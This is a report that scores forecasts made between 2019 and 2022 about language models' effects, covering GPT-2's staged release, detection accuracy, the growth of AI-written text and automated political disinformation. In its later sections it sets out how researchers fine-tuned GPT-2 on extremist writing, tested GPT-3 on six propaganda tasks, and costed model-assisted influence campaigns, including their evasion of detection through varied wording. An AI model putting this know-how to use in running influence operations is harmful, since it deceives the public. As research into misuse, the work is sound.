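# How accurate were early forecasts of language model impacts on science and society?

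## What was being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Between 2019 and 2022, companies, universities, think tanks and individual forecasters published predictions about how large language models would affect scientific research, publishing, politics and work. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It can then write, summarise, translate and answer questions. In this report, a forecast is any statement that something will happen, or is likely to, with or without a probability or a date. Many of the early forecasts had neither, so their measured accuracy depends partly on the scoring method.

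### What forecasters had seen

An LLM takes a stretch of text, calculates how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky et al., 2022), a University of Michigan report that forecasts the effects of LLMs from the history of earlier technologies, divides the making of a model into three steps. Developers collect an enormous body of digitised books and internet text. The model then learns the patterns in it, from word order to the structure of whole documents. Finally, the developers test the model and correct undesirable behaviour by hand. The model does not need separate training for each task, so forecasters could not start from one intended use, which made its effects hard to foresee.

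OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released GPT-3, more than 100 times as large, in June 2020. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about those years, and several remembered GPT-3 as a shock. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, rated GPT-2's common-sense knowledge "near zero" and GPT-3's about two-thirds good. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who had early access to GPT-3, guessed that work that had taken a doctoral student five years would now take a month.

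Few other people could examine GPT-3 themselves, because OpenAI kept its source code private and charged for access. Some academics also doubted that testing a company's product counted as science. As late as April 2022, Okerlund and colleagues wrote that most people knew nothing about the technology. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did," Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine.

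A forecaster writing in 2019 had seen a program that could continue a paragraph. From mid-2020, another program could take on a new task after a few lines of instruction. Nobody had yet seen the general public use either, so predicting everyday use was much bolder in 2019 than it would have been in 2023.

### Preparing for the future and predicting it

Some of the early forecasts come from anticipatory governance, a set of methods for working out a technology's likely effects early enough to shape its design, use and regulation. Its practitioners deny that accuracy is the aim. The political scientist David Guston, its best-known theorist, defines it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a capacity, spread through society, to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible".

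The idea grew up around nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. When Guston and Sarewitz (2002) wrote *Real-time technology assessment*, the US government was spending more than $400 million a year on nanotechnology and promising sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy was warning of self-replicating machines and disaster. Guston and Sarewitz didn't think anyone needed to settle in advance which picture was more accurate. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far ahead, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. They wanted society to treat new technology in a similar way, by making small decisions, watching closely and correcting quickly. Their programme combined studies of similar past technologies, maps of current research, surveys of public attitudes, and discussions in which scientists and lay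 people worked through possible effects together. The 2002 paper used the phrase "anticipatory governance" for something that the unpredictability of technology rules out, but Guston later made it the name of the programme.

In the lecture slides *Anticipatory Governance*, Guston (2011) traced "anticipate" to the Latin for taking something beforehand, linked it to "capacity", and said it was not a synonym for "predict". In *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, which drew on a British geoengineering project, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) listed anticipation as one of four duties, alongside reflexivity (researchers examining their own assumptions), inclusion and responsiveness.

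The best illustration of why some people refuse to have their forecasts scored is the story of the atomic bomb in Guston (2012), *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*. The chemist Frederick Soddy spoke publicly about atomic energy early in the twentieth century, and by 1915 the prospect of nuclear war appalled him. H. G. Wells dedicated a 1914 novel about atomic warfare to Soddy's popular book on radium. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. A year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and wanted to keep it secret because Wells had shown what it would mean. The novel prepared Szilard to recognise a danger, and a story only has to be plausible to do that. Guston does not take the episode as proof that prediction works, since events could easily have gone another way. He compares the situation to a jigsaw with enough orange and black pieces turned up to suggest either a pumpkin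 or a tiger, where someone who waits to learn which is likelier may wait too long.

Researchers have applied this standard to AI. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) had language models generate negative impacts of AI systems and judged the results on coherence, granularity, relevance and plausibility, but did not check whether the impacts later occurred. Aykut et al., in an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies*, raise the political concern that expert knowledge about the future can close off other futures that people might have chosen. Scoring forecasts could make this worse, because the safest way to score well is to predict that little will change.

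So a foresight exercise can be useful even if its forecasts missed, but the forecasts are still worth checking. Preparation takes money and attention, and people who prepare for the wrong danger have less of both for the right one. Guston and Sarewitz themselves hold that small corrective steps succeed only with strong monitoring, and comparing old forecasts with events is a form of monitoring.

The two aims also overlap in practice. Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, concludes from dictionary definitions that such concepts shade into one another, though the piece also quotes a traders' rule that prediction is a belief about what will happen and anticipation is being ready for what might. Okerlund and colleagues write of anticipating implications, but their glossary defines their method as one for "predicting the impact of emerging technologies", and they repeatedly state what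 LLMs "will" do. It is therefore fair to check those statements against what LLMs did.

### Four verdicts

Each forecast below gets one of four verdicts. It is *right* if the change happened at about the size and time stated, through the people or organisations named. It is *partly right* if the change went in the stated direction but the forecast was wrong about its size, its date or the actor behind it. It is *wrong* if the change did not happen, went the other way, or differed so much from the forecast that anyone acting on it would have prepared for the wrong thing. It is *not scorable* if the available evidence cannot settle the question. A note records whether the direction, size, date or actor was wrong.

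Suppose someone wrote in 2020: "By 2023 local newspapers will use language models to write most of their match reports. Half of all sports reporters will lose their jobs. Gamblers will post fake results to move the odds, and readers will lose faith in sports news." This forecast contains four claims, because any one could come true without the others. The forecast and the events in the table are invented.

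| Claim | What happened | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models write most match reports by 2023 | The share passes one half in 2025 | Partly right | Date |
| Half of sports reporters lose their jobs | Newspapers cover more matches and hire more reporters | Wrong | Direction |
| Gamblers post fake results | Fake results spread, but from websites that live on advertising | Partly right | Actor |
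| Readers lose faith in sports news | Nobody surveyed readers before or after | Not scorable | No measurement |

The second claim would have been partly right, but wrong about size, if one reporter in five had lost a job. The first claim could also be counted as wrong about size, because the share in 2023 was too small. We count it as wrong about the date if the share reached the stated level later, and as wrong about size only if it never has.

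Tallies of such verdicts need care because the proportion of claims judged correct depends on how the reader divides a passage into claims. One reader might count three claims where another counts six.

### Probabilities and difficulty

Where a forecaster gave a probability, a finer measure is available. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, and in its simplest form it is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

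Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the score used the plain gap instead of its square, someone who thought an event 60% likely would do best to announce 100%.

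A Brier score still depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to zero by forecasting near-certain events, such as the sun rising, so the scores allow a fair comparison between people only when they answered the same questions, as the entrants in a 2022 forecasting tournament did.

Prose forecasts carry no *p*, and for these the research group Arb devised a rubric that takes account of difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked Arb to check the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. As Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, describes, Arb went through 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. Each got a mark for correctness: 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss,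 2 for unambiguously right. Each also got a mark for difficulty:

| Difficulty | Meaning when the forecaster wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Common knowledge |
| 2 | Most experts already agreed |
| 3 | A guess, but in line with existing trends |
| 4 | Ahead of existing trends, or unusually specific |
| 5 | Far-sighted, without any trend as a guide |

Multiplying the two marks gives a score from 0 to 10.

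The results show why the second mark, for difficulty, matters. Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Asimov's predictions were also detailed and far from obvious, whereas Heinlein's correct ones included the absence of time travel. Karnofsky also cites two earlier studies of forecasters, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but could conclude little from either figure without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

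The rubric also has weaknesses. A wrong prediction scores 0 whether it was cautious or wild, so a writer who gets one prediction of difficulty 5 right and four others wrong averages 2 points, the same as a writer who states five things everybody knows. The rubric also ignores confidence, which Karnofsky deliberately left out of the study. And the person rating difficulty usually knows what happened next, which can make a lucky guess look like common sense.

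### Obstacles to scoring

A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster can always ask for more time. Okerlund and colleagues, for example, expect that "in the long run" efforts to tell human from machine writing will create "cultures of suspicion". A sensible approach is to judge only the direction of such a forecast, not its timing, using evidence up to December 2026. If the forecaster clearly meant a longer period and little has happened so far, the forecast cannot be scored yet.

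Hindsight affects which forecasts people check. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and warned against selecting those famous for having been right. Karnofsky addressed this by choosing writers known for entertaining fiction, and Arb excluded the fiction from the sample. Early forecasts about LLMs can't be selected as cleanly, since people still read some of them because a passage came true or failed badly. An evaluator can at least include the dull claims along with the striking ones.

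It also helps to work from records from the time rather than later recollections. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought science too unpredictable to steer, recalled in 1962 that nobody on a BBC panel in January 1945 could think of a technical use for relativity, only months before the atomic bomb. Guston found the transcript, which shows that Polanyi had told listeners the difference relativity made might be profound, and had talked about its effect on people's picture of the world.

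Some outcomes are not measured by anyone. Machine-written text carries no label, and in the tests of GPT-3 that Okerlund and colleagues cite, people could not tell its writing from a person's. A count of machine-written propaganda or research papers therefore includes only the cases that somebody caught. A low count may mean that few people used the tool, or that many hid it well. In such cases the evidence may be enough to judge whether a forecast got the direction of a change right, but not its size.

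The hardest obstacle to scoring forecasts is the self-defeating forecast, a warning that proves wrong because people heeded it, which is a success for whoever gave it. The biologist Detlev Bronk told the US Congress in 1945 that if social scientists worked alongside natural scientists, many problems "may not arise in the first instance". A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Wells's novel alarmed Szilard into secrecy in 1933, but in 1939 he turned to Einstein for a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb.

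Anyone can excuse a failed warning by claiming that it prevented the harm. Guston and Sarewitz suggested a way to gather evidence in advance. Researchers and lay people would revise a written scenario together, and interviews and diaries would then track what the researchers changed in their work, to see whether the original or a revised scenario came about. Where nobody kept such a record, a warning deserves credit for prevention only if someone took a definite step because of it and there is reason to think the harm would have come without that step. Otherwise the forecast should be scored as wrong, even if the warning seemed useful.

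## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and said in the same post that it would not release the full model. That model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could produce coherent text for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

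OpenAI held the model back because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or faked content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages. This forecast was cautious, because OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" these uses and gave no dates, probabilities or quantities. OpenAI's post also listed benefits, including AI writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents.

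OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the staged release was the right decision, and that some other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

### Four sizes in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing successively larger versions of a model while watching for misuse. The timeline comes from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and outside partners.

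| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Four research groups worked with OpenAI during the staged release. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect the model's output. Much of the evidence on the model's dangers came from these groups. OpenAI's standard agreement with such partners barred commercial use and required a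 progress update every four weeks. Partners also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds.

OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs, through programmers able to build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as those working for states. OpenAI could learn something about the amateurs and programmers from forums, but very little about the well-funded groups, and it knew that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2. It found some talk of misuse on the forums, mostly from people with a weak grasp of the technology. This talk, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage of its own announcement, had declined by mid-May.

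### Tests on readers, extremist text and detectors

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the technology group Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They had three sizes of the model continue the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In an early round, people selected the few most readable stories from every 20 or so attempts. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was about 75%, not significantly different from that for the genuine article.

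Hand-picking stories hides a model's failures, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and their answers were combined into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, which helped OpenAI decide that releasing the full model added little danger. Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic, including one whose story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

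These results are good evidence that GPT-2's stories could pass for the work of a careless human journalist. They provide little evidence about harm, because each reader saw one story on one subject in a survey and could not check or share it.

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested whether GPT-2 could produce propaganda by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of texts. They made four versions, trained respectively on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writing and Marxist-Leninist writing. They prompted each version with the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then prompted it three more times, each time with the last sentence of its own output, and joined the results into a longer text. With about 50 such texts per version, they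 compared the most distinctive words and used an algorithm to sort the texts by topic. The four ideologies separated clearly, though the white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had quoted such arguments to rebut them. The team acknowledged that distinctive vocabulary is a rough measure of ideology, and nobody tested whether the texts would have persuaded a recruit.

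OpenAI ran most of the detection tests itself, using equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest. A much stronger classifier, built by fine-tuning another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest model and needed roughly 70 words of text to pass 90%. Fine-tuning the generating model on Amazon reviews made its text harder to detect, lowering accuracy from about 84% to 76% when OpenAI used GPT-2 itself as the detector.

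When machine-written text is rare, a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. If one text in a hundred is machine-written and the detector errs on 5% of each kind, then among 10,000 texts it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. About five in six of the flagged texts will therefore be human-written. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models grew, and advised platforms to rely more on metadata, such as how fast an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

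### Publicity or rehearsal

Some critics suspected that the caution was mostly publicity. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had released a similar model, Grover, in steps, so he was objecting to the publicity rather than the staged release. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as preparation for stronger systems. He argued that anyone handling dangerous AI research in future would need past cases to learn from, and that OpenAI had to create one because none existed. By that argument, the staged release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless.

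Grover's developers argued that releasing a powerful text generator helps defenders, because their model could spot text by Grover models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI replied that a release also helps attackers. In OpenAI's own tests, RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. This further weakened the case for openness, because defenders needed samples of the output, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the model.

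The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or actual cases. Withholding the model can't explain this, because students at Brown University had published a similar one in August, three months before OpenAI released the full version. OpenAI said at the time that its monitoring would have missed a capable state group.

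Clark's prediction that others would learn from the case was partly right. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI did not repeat the release of successively larger versions with GPT-3, which it kept on its own servers.

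Staged release was also supposed to give society time to adapt. Researchers used those nine months well, but the public was still largely unaware of LLMs in early 2022.

### Who produced the machine-written text

The full GPT-2 had been free to download for three years when ChatGPT appeared, yet there is almost no trace of it in ordinary writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It analysed 687,241 consumer complaints, 537,413 company press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. Its method estimates how much of a whole collection an LLM wrote or substantially changed, without labelling single documents, so it can correct for the false positives that make individual detection so unreliable. For most of these collections, the figures from before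 ChatGPT show the method's estimates when there is little or no LLM-written text.

| Kind of text | Early estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US complaints about financial companies | 1.5%, before ChatGPT | 17.7%, August 2024 |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3%, before ChatGPT | 23.8%, September 2024 |
| Small companies' job postings on LinkedIn | 0–2%, before ChatGPT | 5–10%, October 2023 |
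| United Nations press releases | 3.1%, early 2023 | 13.7%, third quarter of 2024 |

The use of language models for writing rose sharply a few months after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off in late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that either most willing users had already started or the study's detection method misses text from newer models. If the method is missing newer models' text, the later figures are too low and the 2019 forecast that detection would get harder is coming true.

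Estimates for the web as a whole are higher. Astrobobo's *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026) reports that Jonas Dolezal and three co-authors found that 35% of newly published websites contained text that AI had written or helped to write by mid-2025, up from none in late 2022. They found less variety of meaning and a more cheerful tone where AI text was common, but only mixed support for the wider fears about quality. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counted articles rather than websites, so its figure need not match. In its sample of 65,000 web addresses, AI and humans wrote roughly equal numbers of new articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). People also see less AI text than they would if they read pages at random. Graphite found that only 14% of the articles ranked in Google's search results were AI-generated, a figure that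 UTS (2026) repeats.

Much of the new text came from people with ordinary reasons to write. In Liang's data, the LLM share of complaints was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). *The Economist* found a similar pattern in American courts, where civil lawsuits by people without a lawyer doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 41,000. *AI Has Supercharged Internet Content Across Every Domain, Finds The Economist* (2026) reports that 18% of a sample of court complaints from 2026 looked AI-written, and that these did as well as the rest. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 before ChatGPT to about 300,000 by late 2025.

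OpenAI correctly forecast AI writing assistants, which it had listed among the benefits. Its 2019 post was partly right about mass-produced faked text. Large volumes of generated text did appear, but the post was wrong about who would produce it. These figures mostly reflect companies, officials and people with a grievance. They can't show how much of the text was abusive or deceptive, and claims about political campaigns need separate evidence.

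Solaiman and colleagues were more accurate about what would trigger the change. They wrote in November 2019 that because GPT-2 was difficult to use, someone had a reason to build an easy public interface for generating text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse the model. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict, and compared it to an app for making fake videos and a tool for knocking websites offline. Events moved in the direction they forecast. Seven months later OpenAI, which had published the warning, offered GPT-3 through such an interface, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT to the public.

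### Spam, phishing and fraud

The forecast about spam and phishing is much harder to score. Researchers can use public archives to compare complaints and press releases from before and after ChatGPT's release. But victims delete fraudulent messages or never report them, and mail providers keep most of the rest private.

Counting machine-written messages wouldn't show how much language models help fraudsters. Fraudsters were already sending the same templates to millions of people for almost nothing. A model could help them by making each message more convincing, so that more people fall for it, perhaps without any rise in the number of messages. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues thought GPT-2 still needed too much human supervision to produce convincing templates reliably. They also argued that making text cheaper to produce would not by itself enable major abuse, because platforms catch much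 of it through metadata, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Later models removed the first of these obstacles. Criminals probably used a tool that press offices adopted within months, but this is an inference, not a measurement. The forecast can't be scored on the size of the effect, though its direction is plausible.

Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) describes an impersonation case in which criminals cloned a company director's voice and got an employee to transfer $35 million. The case involved synthetic audio, so it isn't evidence for or against a forecast about a program that writes text.

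### Ninety per cent by 2026

The best-known number in this field appears in the same Europol report, which is about deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or sound made with AI). Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote that experts estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic (generated or manipulated using AI) by 2026. The footnote cites only a 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* by the political consultant Nina Schick, and gives no page. A reader could easily assume that the estimate came from the more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in Europol's workshops.

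Schick was less definite in interviews. In February 2021 she told the marketing writer Mark Schaefer that within five to seven years it would become "increasingly evident" that AI wholly or partly generates all the content people engage with. Schaefer recalled that an expert in her book had said three to five years (Schaefer, 2021, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*). Two months later she said that some experts she had talked to expected up to 90% of *audiovisual* content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, a statistic she called "punchy" (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). Her biography on the website of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, says the book predicts that more than 90% of all online content will be synthetic by 2030.

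In the interviews, Schick based the number on the opinion of people she didn't name, with no measurement of how much content was synthetic at the time or model of how fast the share would grow. She told Schaefer that she spoke to many people at start-ups making synthetic media, who had commercial reasons to expect a lot of it. She praised and now advises Synthesia, which sells AI-made video. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, has recalled making an even bolder prediction in about 2020, that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. There is no evidence that Riparbelli was among Schick's experts, but his prediction is a fair sample of opinion in the industry. Riparbelli (2025) wrote in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that the share was hard to measure and would get close to the forecast "in the coming years".

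The 90 percent estimate came to seem more authoritative as others repeated it. Europol had repeated someone else's estimate, in a sentence hedged with "may". By 2025 Axios was attributing the estimate to Europol, and in September 2026 UTS called it "the 90 percent Europol figure".

Taken literally, the words "as much as" and "may" would make the claim compatible with any outcome. Most readers took it as an estimate, and as an estimate it was partly right but overestimated the size of the change. The share of AI text on new websites rose from nothing to about a third in under three years, so people who prepared for a large rise were right to do so. But 35% is far from 90%, and it includes pages that people wrote with some AI help. It also covers only new sites. For synthetic material to make up 90% of everything online, there would have to be nine times as much of it as of all human work on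 the internet, including old pages. Schick's own version of the forecast is about audiovisual content and runs to 2030.

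## Forecasts of automated political disinformation, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 listed misuses that the company could imagine. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers were able to test whether a language model could do a propagandist's work, and two groups based forecasts on the results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, in May 2021. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a workshop in October 2021. Both reports cover influence operations, which are covert or deceptive campaigns to change what a target audience believes or does.

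### GPT-3 at six propaganda tasks

Buchanan and colleagues used Russia's effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, which had needed hundreds of people, as their benchmark. They divided that kind of work into six tasks and tested GPT-3 on each. OpenAI gave them free access to the model.

| Task | What it involves | Result with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
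| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | New stories for a conspiracy theory | Easy imitation of the style, unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Divisive messages for particular groups | Credible within minutes, with a human partner |
| Persuasion | Messages that change readers' views | Changed answers in a survey, with a human partner |

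GPT-3 had more trouble with longer texts. The researchers gave it headlines from three newspapers and used a classifier to check whether the resulting articles matched each paper's style. Only 52% of the New York Times articles did, a result co-author Drew Lohn discussed in an interview on CSET's website. A fine-tuned version of the older GPT-2 did much better. The researchers also had more control over the output when they used extreme headlines than when they used neutral ones.

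*AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) describes a persuasion test that surveyed 1,171 Americans. GPT-3 wrote short messages about withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China, and people selected which ones to use. Respondents rated the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed with the position. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them. In another case, respondents became 54% more likely to agree with a position after reading messages in its favour. Both changes are relative, so a 54% rise could take support from 20% to 31%, or from 50% to 77%.

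The survey was reasonable evidence that GPT-3, with a human editor, could write messages that briefly changed people's opinions. Respondents answered immediately after reading the messages, and the questions were about foreign policy issues that many people rarely think about. The Next Web (2021) called the press coverage "a case of potential versus reality" and pointed out that GPT-3 could not deceive anyone on its own.

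CSET made a fairly careful forecast that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in a disinformation campaign, but could help them write decent messages on a much greater scale than before. "No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA," the team wrote of the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the Russian campaign, in a passage that Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes. The team thought China and Russia could easily deploy a system like GPT-3, though nobody could know whether they would choose to. It considered a flood of automated messages on the internet plausible but not inevitable. Because machine-written text blends in so well, the team advised defenders to go after fake accounts instead of trying to work out who or what had written a post.

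Some researchers already doubted that writing was the expensive part of disinformation. Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, reported that participants at a Stanford workshop on GPT-3 asked whether hiring people might be easier, cheaper and more effective than using a model. One compared the alarm to earlier fears about Photoshop. Most agreed that they could not judge the threat without knowing the economics.

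### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein's team came from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They brought together 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy for two days, then kept working on the draft for months. They organised their forecasts using a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread.

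The team reasoned that cheaper text would attract more propagandists of more kinds, and would favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, and messages would cost less to test. New tactics would appear, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time, an idea that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* took further. Models would also help propagandists who knew little of their target's language or culture. Campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators had often exposed networks of fake accounts by their identical posts, and a model can word every message differently.

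A few stunts and experiments supported this. One researcher had posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages on the forum 4chan. A medical student had sent GPT-2's comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by citizens. In a larger test, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half of them written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students' on some topics, with no difference on others.

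Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves money. Suppose a campaign needs *n* posts and pays its workers *w* an hour. A worker can write *L*ₕ posts an hour or review *L*ᵣ posts that a model has written. A share *p* of the model's posts is usable, and each costs *c* to generate. The two costs are:

People only: *n* × *w* / *L*ₕ

Model and reviewers: (*n* / *p*) × (*c* + *w* / *L*ᵣ)

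When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as *L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ is greater than 1 / *p*. For example, a worker who earns $20 an hour might write 10 posts in that time, at $2 each, or review 100, at 20 cents each. If one machine-written post in five is usable, the worker reviews five on average to get a good one, so each usable post costs $1. If nearly all the posts are usable, the cost falls towards 20 cents. The formula covers only the writing, and a campaign also has to set up accounts and get people to read the posts.

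The team listed several things that could change the outcome, including whether norms would restrain propagandists and when easy-to-use tools would appear. They thought tools mattered a lot, because computer-generated profile pictures had become common in influence operations after a website began offering them free. They wrote that in 2022 no free online tool let people generate text from the best models at scale, though ChatGPT was released a few weeks before the report came out.

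### Seven claims to score

Both groups hedged their claims. Goldstein's team wrote that their projections of technical progress were "not intended as explicit forecasts", and most entries in their table of changes contain the word "may". But they still made two forecasts, a "high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations and a conclusion that the models would probably change such operations significantly.

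Neither group predicted that machine-written propaganda would change who won an election. That claim came from the wider debate. In January 2024, for example, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world and blamed AI for amplifying them. This section covers the claim about elections because many readers took the studies to imply it.

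| Claim | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandists will adopt language models | Right | |
| Writing propaganda will cost less | Right | |
| The volume of propaganda will rise greatly | Partly right | Size |
| Machine-written text will persuade | Right, in trials | |
| Readers will find machine-written text harder to detect | Right | |
| Platforms will find campaigns harder to discover | Not scorable | No count of undiscovered campaigns |
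| AI disinformation will change election results | Wrong for 2024, not scorable for 2026 | Size |

### Adoption and cost

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had found discussion of misuse but no cases. Five years later, in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), the company described five campaigns that had used its models, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks, though this total includes fraud and hacking. It found that most of them had added AI to existing methods.

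In spring 2025 Anthropic reported on a business that used its model Claude to run more than 100 false personas for several political clients. The operators used Claude to write posts, none of which went viral, and to decide when each account should comment on or like other people's posts. Goldstein's team had expected something close to this, both in the role of firms for hire and in the new tactics.

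Morgan Wack and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) provide the best evidence of how using a language model affects a working propaganda outlet. They studied a website with ties to Russia before and after its operators began using one. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results match almost exactly CSET's forecast that people working with a model would produce adequate text at greater scale.

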